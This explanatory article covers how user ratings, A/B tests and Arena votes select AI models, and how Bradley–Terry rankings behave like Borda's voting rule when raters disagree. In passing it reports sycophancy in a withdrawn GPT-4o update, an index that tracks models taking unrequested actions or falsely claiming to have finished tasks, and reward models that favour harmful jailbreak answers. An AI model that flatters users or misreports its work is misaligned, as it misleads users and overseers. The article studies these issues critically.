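# Whose satisfaction counts when AI models are selected by aggregate user preference

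## How do users' ratings decide which AI model gets deployed?

Aggregate user preference is a single figure or ranking that combines many users' ratings, votes or usage. The companies behind AI chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use such measures when deciding which version of a model to release. A model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to write an answer to whatever a user types. Developers can produce many versions of a model by varying its training, and the versions' answers differ in tone, length, frankness and accuracy. Users disagree about which version they like best, so anyone who combines their ratings into one number has to decide whose ratings to include, how to resolve the disagreement, and whether a strong preference counts more than a weak one.

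People who design elections face the same choices. Scholars have studied them since the eighteenth century in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. The AI case is odd because many of the people whose behaviour is counted don't know they are voting, and because the winning version often becomes the default for everyone. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from spring 2025, OpenAI put its weekly users at 500 million and conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference".

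During training, users' ratings push a model towards some kinds of answer and away from others. Later, ratings help developers choose which finished candidate to deploy.

### Training towards what raters like

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company wrote after withdrawing a ChatGPT update, briefly describes how it trains its models. Developers start with a base model that has learned to predict text, then fine-tune it on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. Next, they use reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates each response, and developers adjust the model to make the higher-rated responses more likely.

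Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using a reward based on people's judgements. A rater is anyone whose judgement of an answer the developer records, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user. Raters could not read every answer that a training run produces, so developers first collect a smaller set of judgements. These are typically pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers and marks the better one. Developers use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. Training continues until the answers that raters preferred tend to get the higher numbers. The reward model then scores answers in place of the raters, including answers that no rater has seen. This makes RLHF practical, but any mistakes in the reward model's scores affect the model in training.

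User approval can be one of several signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with its Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave. Staff choose how much weight to give each signal. For the update it later withdrew, OpenAI added another signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

How far does a reward signal move a model? In the textbook version of RLHF the developer rewards high scores and also charges a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The best trade-off between the two has an exact form:

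new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(pressure × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Pressure measures how much the developer cares about reward relative to staying close to the starting model. Real training runs move toward the result this formula gives, but only approximate it.

If a starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and 60% of raters prefer the first, a reward model that fits those votes exactly will score the first answer higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. At a pressure of 1, the trained model gives the first answer 60% of the time, matching the split among raters. At a pressure of 5 it does so 88% of the time, and at 10 it does so 98% of the time. The 40% of raters who prefer the other answer would then hardly ever see it, even though no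 rater's opinion has changed. An answer that was rare in the starting model can also become the most common one. If the starting model gives an answer 1% of the time, and its reward is 2 units higher than that of every other answer, the trained model gives it about 80% of the time at a pressure of 3.

Developers can get a similar effect without further training by having a model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With sixteen independent answers, the chance that the chosen one scores in the top tenth of the model's usual output is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. The same arithmetic holds if the candidates are whole versions of a model and the developer releases the best-rated one. In both cases, selection favours whatever raises the score, including scoring errors.

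### From candidate to release

By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. For each update, developers tested many small adjustments separately and then merged them into one candidate, which went through four kinds of checks.

Offline evaluations are fixed sets of test questions, run without users, that cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats the results as a stand-in for how useful people will find the model. Expert testers, who are experienced model designers and know the Model Spec well, then talk to the candidate model in sessions that staff call "vibe checks". They look for things that the automated tests and user trials might miss.

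OpenAI's safety evaluations can block a launch. In May 2025 they mostly tested whether a malicious user could do direct harm with the model's help, and how the model answered high-stakes questions about suicide or health. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (invented facts presented as true), but used these tests more to track progress than to stop a release. For its most capable models, it added red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and tests of whether the models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

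The last step was an A/B test with ordinary users. In an A/B test, the company gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the new model. OpenAI said it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns.

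User approval was formally one of four checks, but its influence depended on what staff did when the checks disagreed. In April 2025, OpenAI sided with users over the doubts of some of its expert testers, a decision it soon reversed. In May 2025, it promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B test looks good, and to plan, in some cases, an earlier trial phase for users who volunteer. Models have been replaced several times since then, and other developers may well prioritize their checks differently.

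The user feedback signals in an A/B test measure different things. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer without comparing it to another. A side-by-side choice compares two answers, and a user who thinks both are poor may still pick one. Usage data doesn't require users to judge answers at all. The company counts such things as messages sent or the return rate, which is the share of users who come back within some number of days. People come back because an assistant solved their problem, because it didn't and they need to try again, or out of habit, while a user who had one question and got a good answer may never return.

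A model's approval rate also depends on whether each rating or each user counts equally. If nine users each give one thumbs-down and a tenth gives 21 thumbs-up, the model has 70% approval by rating but 10% by user. Both figures are correct, and whoever builds the dashboard decides which one the people in charge of the release will see.

### One vote on Arena

Companies do all of that internally. The best-known public count of users' preferences is Arena, a website where anyone can compare AI models for free. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena before becoming Arena in January 2026.

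The user types a request, say for help with a cover letter, and the site shows two answers side by side without naming the models that wrote them. The user votes for the better one. As Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains, the site then reveals both names and draws new models for the next request. A user who can't decide may keep chatting with both models until one seems better. The site has also offered buttons for a tie and for "both are bad". According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes from users who could not see the names count towards the ranking; Arena keeps votes from a separate mode, where users choose the two models themselves, for research.

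In *Chatbot Arena*, founders Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued for asking users to compare pairs of answers because a large crowd will not share one grading standard (one person's seven out of ten is another's five), but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. Their system favoured pairs of models for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty in the results. To keep frequently shown pairs from dominating the ranking, it weighted each vote by one divided by the probability of drawing that pair.

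The formula adds up votes without correcting for how many each person casts, and the FAQ invites users to vote as often as they like. Someone who votes a hundred times therefore has a hundred times the influence of someone who votes once.

By June 2026, Arena's whole platform had collected more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, and it had over 10 million visitors a month, according to *$100M in eight months*, a post that month by its chief executive, Angelopoulos. The $100 million is annualized revenue from AI Evaluations, a service Arena launched in September 2025 to sell detailed performance analysis to AI developers and other businesses. Some of the companies Arena ranks are therefore also its customers. They pay for what they use rather than a fixed subscription, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October 2026, investors put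 in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

In a June 2025 post, LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed how companies train models and which ones they release. The Next Web (2026) likewise reported that developers consult the rankings before releases and product decisions. Arena's own claim is weak evidence, since it sells evaluations partly on the basis of that influence. The developers' behavior is better evidence. They give Arena unreleased models, which appear in battles under codenames, and only a version that the company decides to release gets a public score under its real name. By April 2025, Arena had counted more than 300 of these pre-release tests. Companies would be unlikely to run them if they ignored the results,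 but the tests don't show how often a vote count changed a decision.

### From votes to scores

To turn millions of separate votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each option one score and predicts who wins a comparison from the difference in scores. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

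If the scores are equal, A's probability of winning is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A's score increases relative to B's. The computer finds the scores under which the votes people cast would have been most probable. With two models, this is easy to do by hand. If A wins 64 of 100 votes, the gap a − b is the natural logarithm of 64/36, about 0.58. With hundreds of models, the computer has to fit all the scores together, and it can predict the result between two models that were never compared directly from their records against others. When Arena adopted the method in December 2023, it counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

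Until then the site had used Elo ratings, as chess does. Elo updates scores after every game, which gives recent games more weight. That suits players who improve, but most models on the site are fixed versions, so Arena moved to a method in which the order of the votes does not matter.

Chess did leave its mark on the units. Arena stretches the scores so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

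probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

The divisor of 400 in the Elo formula is a convention from chess. University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) traces it to the US Chess Federation, which had already treated 200 points as the width of a class of players. Arpad Elo picked a divisor that gives a player with a 200-point lead roughly a three-in-four chance of winning.

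On 22 November 2026 the main board for text conversations, as Arena (2026) published it, rested on 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was twelfth with 1,498. The formula turns such gaps into expected shares of the vote, with ties split evenly:

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes for the leader | Example from the November 2026 text board |
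|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51.0% | Gemini 4 Carbon over Gemini 4 Argon |
| 29 | 54.2% | Gemini 4 Carbon over Muse Spark 1.3 |
| 91 | 62.8% | Gemini 4 Carbon over DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| 100 | 64.0% | |
| 222 | 78.2% | Gemini 4 Carbon over Granite 4.1 8B |
| 400 | 90.9% | |

These margins are narrow. The top model would lose about 46 votes in 100 to the one in twelfth place. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Arena advertises as offering solid performance at a hundredth of the price, would still win about 37 votes in 100 against the leader. Some of the gaps may also be due to chance. Since November 2025, Arena has printed a "rank spread" next to each rank, giving the best and worst place the model could hold given statistical uncertainty. Even if the scores were exact, a company that used them to choose between the top two models would be siding with 51 votes against 49.

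### Choice, satisfaction and interest

A vote on Arena records which answer a user picked, but not how satisfied the user was. The Bradley–Terry model cannot recover satisfaction from these votes because its formula uses only the differences between models' scores. Adding 50 points to every model's score would leave each prediction the same. A comparison between two superb answers can therefore produce the same scores as a comparison between two dreadful ones.

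In their 2024 slides for *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Data from their own site show how much satisfaction can differ from a choice between two answers. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used 1,260,967 Arena votes comparing fixed model versions, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, to test whether people's verdicts on the same pair of models changed over time. They assume each voter has a threshold of acceptable quality. If neither answer reaches it, the voter presses "both are bad"; otherwise the voter picks the better one. Under this assumption, voters whose thresholds rise will reject more pairs without necessarily changing which answer they prefer.

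Chen and colleagues found that, for the same unchanged pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. These votes averaged 17.1% of the total over the whole period. In 2024 the monthly rise was 1.91 points, while the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. The rise also appeared when they followed the same network address over time, as a stand-in for the same voter, so harsher new voters cannot explain all of it. It remained after they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the requests.

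Their figures for the whole platform show that AI improved greatly as measured by users' picks. A typical model from the battles of August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet users rejected both answers in 19.4% of battles at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end, because they had come to expect better models. Winning more comparisons is therefore poor evidence that users are any happier. A fall in thumbs-up ratings may also reflect a change in the users rather than the model, which gives developers a good reason to run an A/B test with both versions in the same week.

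An answer that satisfies users may not be good for them, and they often can't tell when they are asked to rate it. Someone who asks about chest pain and gets a warm, confident and wrong reassurance may prefer it to a blunter answer, be entirely satisfied, and come to harm. The rating is given within seconds, but the harm may appear perhaps weeks later, when no one is collecting ratings. Return rates cover a longer period, but they don't measure whether users benefited from coming back.

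Users' votes are evidently also influenced by how an answer looks. When Arena applied a statistical correction for the length and formatting of answers in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Users may still have chosen well, since a clear layout can make an answer more useful, but a vote count alone can't distinguish formatting that helped them from formatting that only looked good.

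Arena has begun to measure things other than preference. It released an Alignment Index alongside its October 2026 funding round. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that the index measures whether a model takes actions the user did not ask for, attributes statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely reports that it has finished a task. A user could easily miss any of these and vote for the model anyway. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary index, but six weeks later, models from Google, Meta and Anthropic held all of the top fifteen places on Arena's text leaderboard, which is ranked by users' votes.

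## Who rates the models, and how much do they disagree?

Suppose one person has twenty conversations a day with an assistant, another has one a week, and both rate every conversation with a thumbs up or down. The heavy user submits 140 ratings a week and the light user submits one, so a company that compares two versions of its model by these ratings gives the heavy user 140 times as much weight. If it instead counts how many people return within seven days, both users count equally.

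| Signal | Who has a vote | Heavy user's weight against the light user's |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Users who click the buttons | 140 to 1 |
| Messages sent | Everyone in the trial | 140 to 1, if their conversations are equally long |
| Return within seven days | Everyone in the trial | 1 to 1 |
| Arena votes | Volunteers who visit the site | Depends on how often each votes there |
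| Paid comparisons | Contractors | Neither has a vote |

Ten such heavy users in a group of 1,000 would cast 59% of the thumbs votes, even if the other 990 each rated something every week.

The group of contractors who rate models can be very small. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's HH dataset, a public collection of comparisons from 2022, holds 169,352 judgements by 115 people, an average of almost 1,500 each. These raters' preferences can then shape the answers that everyone else receives.

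Some people have no vote under any of these rules. A landlord who asks an assistant to draft an eviction letter can rate the letter, but the tenant who receives it can't. A job applicant also can't rate the summary of their CV that a manager asked an assistant to write. People who tried the product and gave up on it count once, as users who didn't return, and don't appear in any later trial.

### How many users rate anything?

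Cooper and Zafiroglu, in *Constraining Participation* (2024), found no public figure for how many ChatGPT users had ever sent feedback. Figures from a smaller product suggest that users rate very few answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers about 6,300 conversations that 372 developers had with a coding assistant, Cider Chat, over nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs up or down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (one message and its reply), or 0.6%. Those ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at most a third of the developers rated anything.

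Typed praise is scarce too. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that positive feedback makes up 1.25% of users' messages, since people often end the conversation once they are satisfied. Feedback is far more frequent on compar:IA, a French government site built for voting, where visitors compare two anonymous models much as they do on Arena. Its published data contain about 208,000 reactions on 641,277 turns, or roughly one for every three turns, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026).

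Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They sought out people who had given feedback, so their sample can't show what share of all users do. Daily users in the sample were more likely than others to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and people who had worked with AI tools before were more likely to have written comments, though both associations were weak. The 78 respondents who reported giving no feedback through the interface most often said they hadn't known they could. If daily users are also more likely to rate outside this sample, the ratings overrepresent heavy users, who have more conversations to rate and are more inclined to rate them.

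An A/B test compares two versions fairly among the users who rate them, but it doesn't correct for differences between those users and everyone else. If frequent users give most of the ratings and like terse answers, while most users are occasional and prefer explanations, the terse version can get better ratings in a sound test even though most users would rather have the other one.

### Who votes on Arena?

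The vote logs that researchers have studied contain the language of each request and sometimes a scrambled identifier based on the voter's network address, but no ages or occupations. Chen and colleagues counted 491,867 identifiers between May 2023 and August 2024, with fewer than four votes each on average. The most active 1% accounted for 22% of the votes on pairs of unchanged models. Identifiers correspond only roughly to people, because an office may share one address and someone who votes at home and at work has two.

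Voters who had voted at least ten times before were 2.56 percentage points more likely than less experienced voters to reject both answers when judging the same pair of models in the same month. Heavy voters don't explain why such rejections became more common over time, because the rise was almost as fast when Chen and colleagues excluded the most active 1% of voters.

The best breakdown by country covers Search Arena, Arena's section for models that search the web. *Search Arena* (2025) traced 11,650 users to 136 countries. The United States accounted for 18.7% of them, Russia 9.9%, Germany 5.9% and China 5.5%. Users wrote in 71 languages, but 56.4% of requests were in English, 11.4% in Russian and 6.8% in Chinese. More than three quarters of the conversations ended after a single turn, so many voters judged a first answer without seeing how the model handled a follow-up question.

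Volunteers differ from ordinary users in ways that counting them by country doesn't reveal. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French site, reports that its visitors tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools, and that recruitment through schools and institutions reinforces this. Visitors to an arena may also type short, simplified requests to test the models, whereas an ordinary user would have a task to finish. Arena's voters plausibly share both traits, though nobody seems to have checked by comparing them with a sample of ordinary chatbot users.

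### What changes when different people vote

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was the first large attempt to link ratings to detailed profiles of the raters. In late 2023, the team paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models, and included samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from an AI model. They then held up to six conversations each, two on anything they liked, two on something tied to their values and two on an issue that was divisive where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message, in about 50 words each so that length would not sway the ratings, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

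Rankings varied with the raters' location. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Rankings also varied by topic. The open model Zephyr did well on controversial topics and poorly in free conversation, while Claude 2 did the reverse. OpenAI's models ranked significantly lower than they did when Kirk and colleagues applied the same method to Arena's votes. The two projects had different voters, topics and incentives, so the gap can't be attributed to the voters alone.

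Some of the regional movement must be chance, because Kirk and colleagues picked out the largest rises and falls among 21 models, and the largest of many noisy numbers will usually look impressive. When they drew random groups of 100 participants, the top ten models came out fairly even, so a panel of that size can easily pick the wrong model as the best. The low level of agreement between participants is a more robust result. American participants chose the most popular model only 45% of the time when it was shown alongside three others picked at random. That is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but they still preferred another model more often than not. Panels drawn only from men or only from white participants also tended to pick models that served other people less well.

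The HUMAINE leaderboard tested the same idea with far more people. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports how 23,404 paid participants in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. The three researchers, who work for the participant-recruitment company Prolific, recruited for 22 groups, each defined by country and by an age band, an ethnicity or a political affiliation. Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns they named a winner, or a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities.

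One person belongs to several groups, so Petrova and colleagues had to work out whether, say, a young Hispanic Democrat's votes reflected youth, ethnicity or politics. They extended the Bradley–Terry model so that each option has a general score plus an adjustment for each group:

advantage of A over B for a given rater = (A's general score − B's general score) + (A's adjustments − B's adjustments) / √3

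The method raises or lowers a model's score according to the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. It adds these three adjustments and divides the sum by √3 to keep the total on the scale of a single adjustment. It also pulls each adjustment towards zero unless the votes support it, which guards against reading too much into a few odd results. Finally, the researchers reweighted the scores to match the census.

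Rankings varied most with the raters' age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and among older people in both countries. These models date from 2025 and have had successors, so the order is out of date, but the influence of age may well persist.

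A shift of 2.8 places may reflect only a tiny change in votes, because many models in the middle and lower parts of the ranking were statistically indistinguishable. But the groups were of similar size, between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons each, so the fact that age produced about twice the shift that politics did is hard to explain by sampling noise. Older participants also declared slightly more ties (12.5%, against 9.7% for the youngest), so a leaderboard that discards ties would count slightly fewer of their votes.

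Participants chose a winner much less often on trust, ethics and safety, where 65% of verdicts were ties, compared with 10% of verdicts on the overall winner. The models may have been equally trustworthy, but it seems more likely that chats about topics such as sport or recipes gave participants little chance to judge.

Even a large sample can leave few votes for each pair of models once researchers split it by demographic group. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a bigger HUMAINE release, with 174,000 votes on 33 models, and narrows it to 15 models so that each group has enough comparisons. One ethnic group still supplied 14,266 votes and another only 1,392. Spread across the 105 possible pairs of models, the smaller group's votes come to an average of about 13 per pair.

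Arena's votes give different rankings when split by language. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) used about 108,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages to fit separate rankings for languages, language families and types of task. The top five models in the global ranking differed from their global places by 5 to 14 positions on average across language families. Grok-4, one of those five, ranked last of the 52 in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew.

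These shifts probably overstate how much voters disagree. Moondra and colleagues accepted any group with at least 50 votes, so some rankings may have been based on fewer votes than there were models to rank. They also tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. In Italian creative writing, voters preferred a Llama model to a GPT model and OpenAI's o3 to an Amazon model. The method ranked all four, even though no vote compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. Language also affects the models' answers. If a model writes good English but poor Arabic, English speakers will praise it and Arabic speakers will mark it down, even if both groups apply the same standards.

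### Is disagreement error or a real difference?

Moondra and colleagues also calculated how many decisive votes cancel out, meaning that another voter made the opposite choice between the same two models. They report 72% in the text and nearly two thirds in the abstract. The higher figure is less startling than it looks, because a win of 64 votes to 36 is enough to produce it. In that case, 36 votes on each side cancel, or 72% of the total. That split could come from voters who can barely tell the answers apart or from two groups with firm, opposite tastes. Because the data don't identify voters, Moondra and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations.

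There is a strong case for treating disagreement as error when a question has a right answer. If each rater independently finds it 60% of the time, a majority of 101 raters finds it about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes standard training methods as making much the same assumption, that raters are interchangeable and their conflicting votes are noisy readings of a single truth. The paper grants that these methods have worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. For a sum, a date or a program that either runs or crashes, adding raters and taking a majority vote is a sensible way to correct mistakes.

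The arithmetic depends on raters making their mistakes independently. If 60% of raters share a misconception, the majority in a panel of 101 will be wrong about 98% of the time. Petrova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, which found that human raters give too little weight to factual errors and are swayed by an assertive tone. When the same tone misleads many raters, their errors don't cancel out. On a specialist question, a single rater who disagrees with the rest may be the only one who noticed the mistake.

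Outside factual questions, there is no single correct answer about which response is better. If 60% of users want a short answer to a question about wedding gifts, asking a thousand more people will make that percentage more precise, but it won't make the other 40% mistaken. PRISM's survey suggests which priorities users share and which they don't. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' agreement that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter averaged between 86 and 89, with little spread. Their agreement that it matters whether a model reflects their values averaged 54, with answers scattered widely on both sides.

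*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why raters disagree. The researchers obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets whose publishers had released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people had compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people had scored the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs. The researchers called a pair divergent if raters disagreed about which answer was better, excluding pairs where everyone was nearly indifferent. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divergent.

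The reported agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Both values are low for data that developers use as a training target.

Those rates don't rule out carelessness. If each of four raters picked the wrong answer one time in eight, at random, about 41% of pairs would have at least one dissenter. So the researchers read samples of the divergent pairs and classified the causes. A pair could have several:

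| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty of the answer | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One way of refusing against another | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

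Only a minority of the disagreements involved factual errors or broken output. Much more often, raters wanted different things. One user had overheard a mention of Schrödinger's cat and asked for an explanation. One answer named the interpretation of quantum mechanics that Schrödinger was attacking, while the other kept to the general idea. Which is better depends on how much physics the reader knows. When asked to "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a database and the other displayed a command prompt, and both are fair readings of the request.

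The classification involves judgement, and the samples were small. Three of the researchers labelled 50 fresh examples from each dataset, and they agreed on the causes with a kappa of just under 0.6. Still, so many of the disagreements arose from style or an ambiguous request that a few mislabelled examples would not change the finding. A developer who replaces each split vote with its majority label discards the information in these disagreements before training begins.

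Raters can agree with one another and still misjudge how satisfied users were. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined an assistant that guides people through recipes and DIY jobs. Outside annotators read 100 conversations and judged whether each had gone well. They agreed with one another 80% of the time (kappa 0.59) but matched the users' own ratings only 61% of the time (kappa 0.22). Users had rated 60 of the conversations positively, so an annotator who called every conversation a success would have matched them 60% of the time. A company that relies on contractors because they are consistent may be measuring the contractors' shared standards rather than users' satisfaction.

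### Disagreement that the answers conceal

Votes can only show disagreement about the answers people are given. One grieving user may want religious comfort, while another wants secular advice. If both answers are secular, the religious user's vote records which one was less unsuitable, and the two users may well vote the same way. Their votes then look like consensus even though they wanted different kinds of answers.

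Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested how often this could happen. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, drawn from a set of 60, with four answers to choose from. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama model, and the researchers prepared the other three. For most requests, those three varied along one of two dimensions that the World Values Survey uses to compare cultures. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. Two of the prepared answers were at opposite ends of the dimension, and the third was balanced between them.

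In all five countries, people's choices spread widely across both lines, with the largest cluster near the middle. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and had another AI model classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of the human scores were in the region the models occupied.

Someone may prefer a traditional answer and still be happy with a secular one, so that figure doesn't measure how many people the models satisfy. The main analysis also excluded every choice in which the participant picked the default Llama answer, which removed the cases where people liked an ordinary model's answer. The finding about the range of answers doesn't depend on those choices. When a model produced four answers to the same request, about as many as raters usually see, 60–80% of the sets contained no traditional answer,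 or no security-minded one. Raising the randomness of the models' wording didn't reliably help.

This may partly explain why length and format are such prominent sources of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*. If two answers express the same outlook, raters have little to disagree about except presentation. Low disagreement on moral or cultural matters in an ordinary preference dataset is therefore weak evidence that raters share an outlook.

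Zhang, Milli and colleagues got a wider range of answers by asking one model to write four together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded answer rose from 30% to 53%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For 2,582 of the requests, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how a group divides over them.

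They also checked whether the wider choice helps a model learn what different people want, which personalization would require. After training on ordinary sets of answers, models barely shifted towards the values the training labels favoured, even when the answers came from 21 different models. After training on the deliberately varied sets, models beat their original versions in about 70–90% of comparisons. An AI judge both supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make a preference learnable, but does not show whether people who hold that preference would like the resulting model.

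## What voting rule does a ranking by win rate apply?

When users disagree, the Bradley–Terry fit determines whose preference prevails in the same way as an election rule that the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781. An option's Borda score is its average share of votes against the other options, and Borda's rule puts the option with the highest score first.

Suppose 100 users compare three versions of a model. Fifty-one of them rank the versions A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A.

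| Version | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 51% | 51% | 0.51 |
| B | 49% | | 100% | 0.745 |
| C | 49% | 0% | | 0.245 |

A beats each rival by 51 votes to 49, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that wins a head-to-head majority vote against every other. Yet B has the higher Borda score, 0.745 to 0.51, because it only narrowly loses to A and beats C unanimously. A Bradley–Terry fit also ranks B first. On Arena's scale, B would lead A by about 123 points, which implies that B would take 67% of the votes against A, rather than the 49% it actually takes.

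### Why the fit produces Borda's ranking

The proof assumes that the developer has unlimited votes, that users compare every pair equally often, and that the computer can set each option's score freely. Let p(i, j) be the share of users who prefer option i to option j, and let q(i, j) be the share that the scores predict. The best fit is the set of scores that maximizes the sum, over all pairs, of

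p(i, j) × ln q(i, j) + p(j, i) × ln q(j, i)

1. Raise option i's score slightly and leave the others alone. The sum changes in proportion to i's actual shares minus its predicted shares, added up over all its rivals.
2. At the best fit no small change can increase the sum, so that difference is zero for every option. Each option's average predicted share therefore equals its average actual share, which is its Borda score.
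3. The options face slightly different opponents, since none of them competes with itself. To even this out, give each option an imaginary tie against itself. This adds half a vote to every total, actual and predicted, so the order by Borda score stays the same, and all the options now face the same list of opponents.
4. Against the same opponents, an option with a higher score has a higher predicted share in every contest, and so a higher average. The order by fitted score is therefore the order by Borda score.

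In the example, the fitted scores reproduce every average vote share but mispredict every individual contest. They predict that B wins 67% of votes against A and 82% against C. The true figures are 49% and 100%, but both pairs average 74.5%.

Developers often add a small penalty on large scores so that an option that never loses doesn't get an infinite score. The penalty doesn't change the order, because the predicted average plus the penalty term still rises with the score.

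The second step dates to Zermelo in 1929, according to the history that Halpern and colleagues give. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, Ford also rediscovered it, and Daniels and Jech restated it later. All of them assumed that the votes follow one set of scores. If they do, the higher-scored option in any pair also wins a majority against the other, so averaging shares and counting majorities give the same order. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in roughly the form above in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, then applied it to RLHF, where raters with different tastes make the assumption doubtful.

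Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. In Anthropic's HH dataset, raters were told to pick the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the combined model. The combined model averaged the two instructions as if they were two groups of voters, without anyone having decided how much each should count.

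### The score depends on the opponents

A Borda score is an average over opponents, so it changes when the opponents change. If the company drops C from the trial, A beats B by 51 to 49 and comes first. If C stays but rarely appears, the fit gives contests with C less weight. C can still decide the winner, because A takes the lead only when C makes up less than 2% of the options drawn for comparison.

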